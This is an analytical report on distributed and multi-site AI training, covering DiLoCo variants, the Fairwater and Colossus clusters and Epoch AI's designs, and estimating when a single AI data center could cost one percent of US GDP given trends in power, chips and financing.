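Splitting training across eight copies of the 2.4-billion-parameter model required the equivalent of 26 percent more computing. By the same formula, splitting training across four copies of the 10-billion-parameter model required about 6 percent more. The four-copy penalty didn't shrink between 2.4 billion and 10 billion parameters, so it may not vanish in much larger models.

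Later variants have reduced the penalty without always removing it. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) used a 178-million-parameter model to test other ways of calculating and combining the updates. With eight copies, they brought the loss more than 2 percent below DiLoCo's. *AutoLoCo* (September 2026) adapts the timing of the exchanges. It needed 73 exchanges, compared with DiLoCo's 100, and reached a loss of 2.784, compared with 2.802. Ordinary data parallelism still did better, at 2.723.

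In Google's newest version, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), each group of chips sends pieces of its model to a central program, which merges whatever has arrived without waiting for slow or broken groups. Google used eight groups to train a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens (pieces of text). The model averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks and 58.8 on image benchmarks, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for a model trained the ordinary way. After a further round of training, it did worse than the ordinary model on a knowledge test and much better on a mathematics test, which looks more like noise than a real difference. Google also found that the two methods gave similar results in models of up to 9 billion parameters.

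All these models are small by 2026 standards. A common estimate is that a training run takes six operations per parameter per token. That puts the 5-billion-parameter model at 3 × 10^22 operations, about 1/3,000 of 10^26, the level that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below.

The largest public run of this type produced *Covenant-72B* (2026), a model with 72 billion parameters. Anyone with suitable hardware could join over an ordinary internet connection, and the organizers report that the model is broadly competitive with conventionally trained models of similar size. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), which introduced the method behind the run, reports that the model was trained on a trillion tokens. By the same rule, the run took about 4 × 10^23 operations, still less than 0.5% of 10^26.

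Unlike Covenant, which relies on volunteers, a company that owns all its campuses can lay its own fiber and doesn't have to worry about whether participants are honest. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) therefore uses "distributed" for one owner with several sites and "decentralised" for many independent participants. Epoch AI finds that training over the public internet is growing about twentyfold a year but is unlikely before 2030 to gather as much computing power as the leading companies have.

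### Epoch AI's design for a 10-gigawatt run

In 2025, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* presented a design for training a very large model without a very large site. The design uses 23 data centers in the eastern United States, built beside existing gas power plants that each have about 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. A 4,800-kilometer ring of fiber connects the data centers, which together have 10 gigawatts of facility power.

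The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters and trains for 100 days, using 5 × 10^28 operations. The sites exchange gradients at every step, without DiLoCo or anything like it. The design allows an exchange to take up to 5 percent as long as the computing:

Time per step: 100 days ÷ 1.8 million steps ≈ 4.8 seconds

Time to send the gradients: 1.1 petabits ÷ 6 petabits per second ≈ 0.19 seconds

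Delay around the ring: 4,800 km × 5 microseconds per km ≈ 0.02 seconds

At worst, the distance between sites adds five days to the run. The network would cost $410 million: $290 million to bury the fiber and $120 million for switches. That is less than 1 percent of the $90 billion that Epoch AI budgets for constructing the data centers, and under 0.2 percent of the total once the $150 billion of computers is included.

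The weakest assumption is the batch size. Epoch AI extrapolated from published research to a batch of 1.1 billion tokens, but the largest batch for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, was 63 million. Smaller batches make steps shorter and exchanges more frequent. With batches of 63 million tokens, the same hardware would finish a step in about 0.3 seconds, and an exchange of 0.2 seconds could slow training by more than three quarters. The company would then need much faster links or a method like DiLoCo.

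Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses as long as they can get enough power, and to link sites mainly for clusters above 10 gigawatts. Every link between sites adds a possible point of failure, and each region has its own permits, regulators and labor market. A single campus would also suit any future training method that needed more communication. However, utilities are more willing to supply several moderate loads than one very large one.

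### Announced networks and documented runs

Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (November 2025) describes a dedicated optical network, the AI WAN (wide area network), which connects the Fairwater sites to each other and to older supercomputers. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* gives the network's length as 120,000 miles of fiber, some of it new and some bought years earlier. Alistair Speirs, a Microsoft manager, described "a network of sites supporting that one job".

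The announcements describe what the network can do, but neither names a model that Microsoft or OpenAI trained across both sites. They couldn't have done so at full scale in November 2025, when only Atlanta was running. The Wisconsin site started up the following April. Mark Russinovich, a senior Microsoft engineer, said at the time of the announcement that companies would need to train across regions but that "nobody's really run into that problem yet".

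Microsoft says it can also use the network to move different kinds of work between sites to keep the chips busy, so traffic between Wisconsin and Atlanta doesn't by itself show that the two sites are training one model.

The clearest recent evidence about Microsoft's own training comes from a run at a single site. Microsoft AI, the division that develops the company's models, trained the base model for MAI-Thinking-1 on 8,192 GB200 chips (Microsoft AI, 2026). If each chip used as much power as the GB200s in Colossus 2, the run would need about 18 megawatts, or 3 percent of the power available at the Atlanta site.

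Google has the longest record of training models across multiple data centers. SemiAnalysis reports that Google trained Gemini 1 Ultra this way, and in 2024 it described Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as all working on plans to spread training over several campuses. For Gemini 2.5, Google divided the run among nearby buildings using data parallelism. Epoch AI estimates that the run used only about 40 megawatts, and suspects that the buildings may all have been on one campus in New Albany, Ohio, which would count as one site by its usual definition.

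In April 2026, Google disclosed a training run over much longer distances. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times faster than conventional training would have been on the same links. The technical paper describes this comparison as somewhat contrived, because a company planning a large run would reserve much more bandwidth. The run shows that the method works over real long-distance connections, although the model was far smaller than the ones Google sells.

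In 2025 Nvidia tested ordinary data parallelism at a larger scale by training a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart, a little less than the distance from Wisconsin to Atlanta. Nvidia reports a scaling efficiency of 96 percent for its multi-site software, meaning that training ran at 96 percent of the speed it would have reached if communication between sites took no time. This was a demonstration, not a commercial training run, but it is the best public evidence that Microsoft's plan is technically sound.

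### The two Fairwater sites as one cluster

If Microsoft used the Wisconsin and Atlanta sites for one training run, the run could use the combined hardware of both. Wisconsin's estimated cost is $14.0 billion now and $85.7 billion when complete, while Atlanta's stays at $24.1 billion.

| | IT power | H100-equivalents | Capital cost | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sites, mid-2026 | 1.0 GW | 1.2 million | $38.1 billion | 0.12% |
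| Both sites, May 2028 (projected) | 2.9 GW | 5.3 million | $109.8 billion | 0.33% |
| Both sites, with Wisconsin's October plan and newer chips | 3.1 GW | – | $142 billion | 0.43% |

The network adds little to these totals. At Epoch AI's price of $53,000 per kilometer, burying a new cable along the 700-mile route would cost about $60 million, or 0.16 percent of what the two sites have cost so far. Two fiber pairs in that cable could carry the 100 terabits per second in the earlier example.

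Linking the two Fairwater sites hasn't so far produced the largest cluster. Colossus 2 cost an estimated $47.3 billion by late November 2026 and has about 20 percent more computing capacity than both Fairwater sites together. In 2028 the link would add 28 percent to the cost of the Wisconsin site, far less than that site's own growth would add.

If the method works, training runs will extend beyond two sites. Microsoft intends to connect other campuses as it builds them, and Russinovich said at the time of the announcement that the infrastructure required to train models was already "not just one datacenter, not two, but multiples of that".

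### Whether the cost of one site still matters

Cotra's ceiling applies to a whole training run, wherever its hardware is located, so one could argue that the cost of a single site is no longer informative. Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design is a good example. At the standard rate, its 23 sites would cost about $280 billion in total, or 0.85 percent of GDP, but the largest would cost only about $22 billion, or 0.07 percent. A company could build a cluster costing close to one percent of GDP without any individual site looking unusual.

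Changes in how developers train models strengthen this argument. A growing part of training is generating practice data and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and learns from the results. Different sites can make these attempts independently, so Epoch AI considers this work easier to spread out than the main stage of training. A developer could already be training one model this way across several campuses, without the special methods above and without telling anyone.

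People who expect most runs to stay on one site cite the network's cost, its reliability and the other demands on the hardware. Cost is the weakest objection, since the fiber adds less than 1 percent to the price of the sites in both examples.

Reliability is a more serious problem. OpenAI describes synchronous training as a "failure amplifier" because one broken connection can stall every chip in the job, an effect that grows with the size of the job. Google researchers simulated a cluster of 1.2 million chips, each failing once a year on average, a rate they chose arbitrarily. At that rate, a chip fails about every 26 seconds. Ordinary data parallelism would do only 58 percent of the useful work it would without failures, even with software that works around failed chips. Eight decoupled groups would do 88 percent, because a failure stops one group while the other seven continue. Decoupling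 weakens the objection to using several sites, but it isn't a reason to build them, since all eight groups could be on the same campus.

The best reason to expect single-site runs for now is that developers also need their hardware for experiments and customers. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimates that Fairwater Atlanta could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month, and the site has since doubled in capacity. It could finish 10^26 operations in about six days at the 25 percent utilization assumed earlier for H100-class chips. A developer with a site that large gains little by adding a second one to the same run, and doing so takes the second site away from other work.

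The price of the largest site is therefore still a reasonable bound for most training runs in 2026. If models become too large to train at one site, that bound will be less reliable, and the right figure will be the combined cost of all the sites a run uses. The combined cost of the two Fairwater sites is about a ninth of the one-percent line today and about a third in 2028.

Linking sites makes much less difference if the ceiling applies to the amortised cost of the run, because a chip-hour costs about the same wherever the chip is. A three-month run on both Fairwater sites at their projected size would cost about $5.8 billion, or 0.018 percent of GDP. Even assembling hardware worth one percent of GDP would require Microsoft to link about fourteen sites as expensive as Atlanta and use them for nothing else during the run.

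## When one cluster could cost one percent of US GDP

If the largest AI site keeps growing at the rate seen since mid-2024, its cost will reach one percent of US GDP in about May 2029. But the largest project now under construction will cost about a quarter of one percent of GDP when it is complete in 2028, so a date between 2030 and 2032 seems likelier than 2029. Perhaps no single site will ever reach one percent, because a company can spread the same money over several.

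### The size of a one-percent site

The one-percent line is $331 billion. How much IT power that buys depends on the price per gigawatt:

$331 billion ÷ $38 billion per gigawatt ≈ 8.7 GW

$331 billion ÷ $50 billion per gigawatt ≈ 6.6 GW

The lower price is Epoch AI's standard rate. The higher comes from Meta's plan for Hyperion and suits a site that opens late in the decade with newer chips. Such a site would have five to seven times the IT power of Colossus 2 in late November 2026. With cooling and other overheads, it would draw roughly 8 to 12 GW. Epoch AI puts New York State's peak demand at about 31 GW, so one campus would need a quarter to two fifths of that.

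### The date by trend

Epoch AI measured how fast the largest sites are growing by tracking each new record for a single site's IT power since mid-2024. There were six records, from Google's Papillion campus in August 2024 (237 MW) to Colossus 2 in June 2026 (946 MW). Fitting a constant growth rate to these records gives a doubling time of ten months, with a 90 percent interval of 8 to 13 months.

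Suppose that cost grows in step with power, starting from the $47.3 billion estimated for Colossus 2 in late November 2026, and that GDP grows by 4 percent a year in current dollars. If t is the number of years until the two meet:

$47.3 billion × 2^(1.2t) = $331 billion × 1.04^t

t ≈ 2.5 years, or May 2029

The cost of a cluster has to rise sevenfold to reach one percent of US GDP. That is 2.8 doublings, which take 28 months at one doubling every 10 months. GDP growth adds about six weeks because it raises the dollar amount that equals one percent. The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row.

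| Assumption | Date | IT power of the site |
|---|---|---|
| As above | May 2029 | 9.6 GW |
| Doubling every 8 months | November 2028 | 9.4 GW |
| Doubling every 13 months | February 2030 | 9.9 GW |
| Doubling every 20 months | January 2032 | 10.7 GW |
| $50 billion per gigawatt | January 2029 | 7.2 GW |
| GDP grows by 6 percent a year | June 2029 | 10.1 GW |
| Doubling every 20 months and $50 billion per gigawatt | May 2031 | 7.9 GW |

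The date depends far more on the doubling time than on anything else. A price rise of almost a third brings the date forward by only four months, and faster GDP growth delays it by a few weeks. An error of a factor of 1.4 in Epoch AI's power estimate for Colossus 2 would move it by about five months.

The ten-month doubling time may be slightly too short. Colossus 2's 1,246 MW in November was 5.3 times the record set almost 28 months earlier, in 2024, so the record doubled every 11.7 months on average. At that rate, the largest cluster would cost one percent of US GDP in October 2029.

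### Why the seven-month doubling is the wrong trend

Epoch AI also tracks the record for computing capacity at one site, a faster trend that is easy to mistake for growth in cost. The record has doubled every seven months, or grown by a factor of 3.3 a year, while power has grown by a factor of 2.3. The computing a site gets from each watt has therefore grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year.

Owners have paid little extra for that improvement, because the price of AI chips per watt has stayed almost flat. Applying the seven-month doubling to cost would put the crossing in August 2028, nine months too early. Epoch AI expects Hyperion's first phase to be roughly on the trend for computing capacity in early 2028, but with only about half the power that the power trend predicts.

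The price per watt may rise. If Vera Rubin costs as much as Bernstein and Nvidia suggest, cluster costs will grow somewhat faster than power for a few years, though still more slowly than computing capacity.

### The date by known projects

The largest site in Epoch AI's projections is Fairwater Wisconsin, with 2.263 GW in May 2028. Its estimated cost of $85.7 billion is 0.26 percent of present US GDP, or just under 0.25 percent of GDP in 2028. If capacity doubled every ten months from Colossus 2's November figure, a site would reach 4.2 GW by May 2028.

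Part of the disagreement arises because Epoch AI's database includes a planned site only if construction has started and the project has a significant chance of completion. The fastest builders go from empty land to a working site in less than two years, so a company could break ground in mid-2027 and still open a site in May 2029. The list of known projects is therefore of little use for forecasting 2029.

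Forecasts should be more reliable for 2028. Epoch AI believes it has found most of the sites that will set records through that year, yet the three it expects in 2028 all fall between the 2nd and 3rd percentiles of the range the trend predicts. Expansions of existing sites could fill some of the gap, but large projects tend to be delayed, as Fairwater already has been.

The other part of the disagreement comes from the trend, which is based on six data points. In two of them, New Carlisle broke its own record. Epoch AI ran 10,000 simulations that varied the dates and power figures within their likely errors. Most gave growth of 1.5 to 2.9 times a year, and at the slow end of that range, all five projected records fit the trend.

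A line through the projected sites also grows by a factor of 1.5 a year, doubling every 20 months. At that pace, a single site would cost one percent of US GDP in early 2032. Epoch AI calls this weak evidence of a slowdown because it depends on five forecasts. It still deserves some weight, because those forecasts describe actual construction, and the trend for 2028 would require a 4 GW site that nobody appears to be building.

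### Larger sites that companies have proposed

In early December 2026, Elon Musk said Colossus 2's IT power would double in about 30 days, according to TMTPost's Chinese-language news item *马斯克：Colossus 2数据中心IT电力容量将在约30天内翻倍*. That would bring it to roughly 2.5 GW, more than Epoch AI projects for any site through 2028. At the standard rate, the site would cost $95 billion, or 0.29 percent of GDP. If the cost then doubled every ten months, it would reach one percent of GDP in August 2028.

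The timing is doubtful. A week earlier, Musk had said that a new 500-kilovolt grid connection would bring the site almost 1 GW more power. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) notes that the Tennessee Valley Authority had confirmed neither the amount nor the date, and that its last documented approval was for more than 100 MW. Even 1 GW would supply only about 0.7 to 0.8 GW of IT power after overheads, short of the 1.25 GW that doubling requires. The servers and networking would also cost about $32 billion, three quarters of what SpaceX's AI business spent in total from 2023 through June 2026. A doubling by early January is therefore implausible, though some growth beyond Epoch AI's projection of 1.5 GW is plausible in 2027.

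SpaceX has also applied to build a much larger campus in Cochise County, Arizona, which Musk named Colossus 3 in November. According to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026), it could draw up to 6 GW, and a local television station puts the cost at $50 billion. That is about $8 billion per gigawatt, so it can't include the chips. If the 6 GW includes cooling, the finished site would cost $163 billion to $190 billion at the standard rate, or 0.49 to 0.57 percent of GDP.

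Occhino (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceX is betting $74 billion on AI data centers*, gives a combined price for the Arizona campus and another in Texas. Subtracting Arizona's share leaves $24 billion for Texas. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk wants to build a $24 billion gas-powered AI supercomputer* describes the Texas campus as a 10 GW site. With chips, 10 GW of IT power would cost $380 billion, which is more than one percent of US GDP. But $24 billion for 10 GW is only $2.4 billion per gigawatt, too little even for xAI's unusually cheap construction. SpaceX's earlier target for the whole company in 2027 was also 10 GW, and the headline may mistakenly apply that figure to the Texas campus.

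Of the clusters under construction, Hyperion, at $250 billion, remains the closest to one percent of US GDP. OpenAI's campus in Pike County, Ohio, could come closer if it used all 8 GW the company has secured there, but only the first 800 MW has been scheduled.

### How earlier forecasts have held up

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, April 2025) studied about 500 AI clusters built since 2019. The hardware cost of the leading clusters had grown by a factor of 1.9 a year, and their power needs had doubled roughly every 13 months. It projected that, if those trends continued, a leading cluster in June 2030 would have $200 billion of hardware and need 9 GW of power, including cooling. The buildings would add about $90 billion, bringing the total to $290 billion, or 0.88 percent of present US GDP.

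The comparison below uses Epoch AI's power estimates for Colossus 2, a ratio of 1.4 between facility power and IT power, and the standard hardware price.

| | Forecast for June 2026 | Colossus 2, June 2026 | Forecast for June 2027 | Colossus 2, late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power, including cooling | 0.6 GW | 1.3 GW | 1 GW | 1.7 GW |
| Hardware cost | $14 billion | $25 billion | $25 billion | $32 billion |

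Colossus 2 reached the hardware cost forecast for June 2027 a year early, and its power was twice the forecast for June 2026. The forecasts were low partly because they used growth rates for all leading clusters, including government machines, which had grown more slowly. Pilz and colleagues pointed out that using only company-owned clusters would have produced higher forecasts.

That lead may not last. They forecast 2 GW for June 2028, when Fairwater Wisconsin should have about 2.7 GW including cooling, only about five months ahead of their schedule. If Epoch AI's projects are a good guide, the slower trend from 2025 will be nearly right for 2028.

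In 2023 Epoch AI forecast that a single training run, rather than a whole site, would cost $233 billion in 2032 on a faster growth path or in 2040 on a slower one. The faster path implies a run of about $0.5 billion by the end of 2026 and the slower one about $0.6 billion, which is too small a difference for 2026 data to separate them. Known and estimated costs range from about $0.2 billion for 10^26 operations to perhaps $1.2 billion for GPT-6 Astra, and they fit both paths.

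A cluster that cost one percent of US GDP in 2029 wouldn't confirm the 2032 date, either. Three months of training on it would cost less than $20 billion, so the cost of a training run would still have to double several times to reach Epoch AI's threshold.

### Electricity

Pilz and colleagues expected power to be the main limit on the largest clusters, and events in 2026 support that view. They thought a 2 GW cluster was probably feasible by 2028, but that a 9 GW cluster in one place by 2030 would face severe problems with permits and equipment. No industrial site was known to use several gigawatts.

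Grids can't supply that much power quickly. Voltgrid News cites a local report that Colossus 3, in Arizona, would run on gas turbines until the regional utility could generate the 6 GW SpaceX has requested. SpaceX has offered to pay $3.6 billion for grid upgrades. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data centers* (2026) finds that the largest sites proposed in the first half of 2026 still planned to generate all their own power.

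Power plants would make up a small share of the cluster's cost. Berg and Ho estimated that gas plants for a 7.4 GW cluster would cost about $8 billion, which implies around $13 billion for 12 GW, or 4 percent of the cost of a site that costs one percent of US GDP. Getting the equipment and building the plants quickly is harder than paying for them. Plants above 3 GW have historically taken about five years to build, although a developer can shorten that by installing many smaller units, as xAI did in Mississippi.

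Those units are in demand everywhere. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counted 177 GW of planned gas plants dedicated to data centers, twenty times the newly planned gas capacity that Berg and Ho expected the United States to add in 2027. Many of these plants will never be built, but a developer that wants 12 GW of turbines by 2029 has to compete with every other serious developer. Berg and Ho thought a 7.4 GW site was feasible by the end of 2027 only because they assumed the government would use emergency powers to put it at the front of the queue.

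Local approval is another risk. Arizona's attorney general asked Cochise County to delay its December vote on Colossus 3. Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution* describes opposition to data centers as surging, though many very large ones are still going ahead.

### Chips

A site with 8.7 GW of IT power would hold about 2.5 million Vera Rubin chips, based on Bernstein's figure for power per rack. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the world could make between 7.4 million and 144 million AI chips a year by 2030. One site would use 2 to 34 percent of a year's production, so chip supply would be a serious limit only if production were near the low end of those estimates.

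Supply would be a tighter limit today. A site costing one percent of US GDP, built with the same chips as Colossus 2, would have the computing capacity of about 10 million H100s. That is half of all the AI computing capacity that manufacturers had sold worldwide through 2025, by Epoch AI's count. In *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed*, Arnold (2026) puts the IT capacity of all data centers under construction at the end of September 2026 at just over 23 GW. The site's capacity would equal nearly two fifths of that.

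### Borrowing

A company that built the site in two and a half years would spend an average of $132 billion a year, about what Meta expected to spend on all its projects in 2026. Arnold expects the 14 largest listed data center operators to spend close to $750 billion in 2026, up from just under $450 billion in 2025. The industry spends enough to build a one-percent site, but a single owner would have to commit most of its budget to it.

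It would also have to borrow. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Companies in that position can keep growing only with outside money or higher revenue. Epoch AI's August case study of Anthropic still concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing. That seems right for sites of 1 or 2 GW, which lenders have financed repeatedly. But a site costing one percent of US GDP would need roughly eleven times the total financing for Hyperion's first buildings, and its lenders would depend on one grid connection, one set of permits and probably one tenant.

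### Several sites instead of one

A company can avoid most of these limits by building in several places, and training methods that link campuses reduce the disadvantages of splitting up. The clearest example is SpaceX, which aims for about 13 GW in 2027 and already has 3.6 GW under construction at several sites, according to *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026). Knuhtsen and his coauthors have identified more than 9 GW of possible capacity and think the target is achievable.

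At the standard rate, 13 GW of IT power would cost $494 billion, or 1.5 percent of GDP. If the 13 GW includes cooling, the cost would be $353 billion to $412 billion, still more than 1 percent of GDP. SpaceX's AI business was spending at a rate of $63 billion a year in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, it would take more than five years to spend even $353 billion. The 2027 target looks far too early unless customers or lenders pay for most of the chips. The 3.6 GW under construction would cost up to $137 billion, or 0.41 percent of GDP, spread across more than one site.
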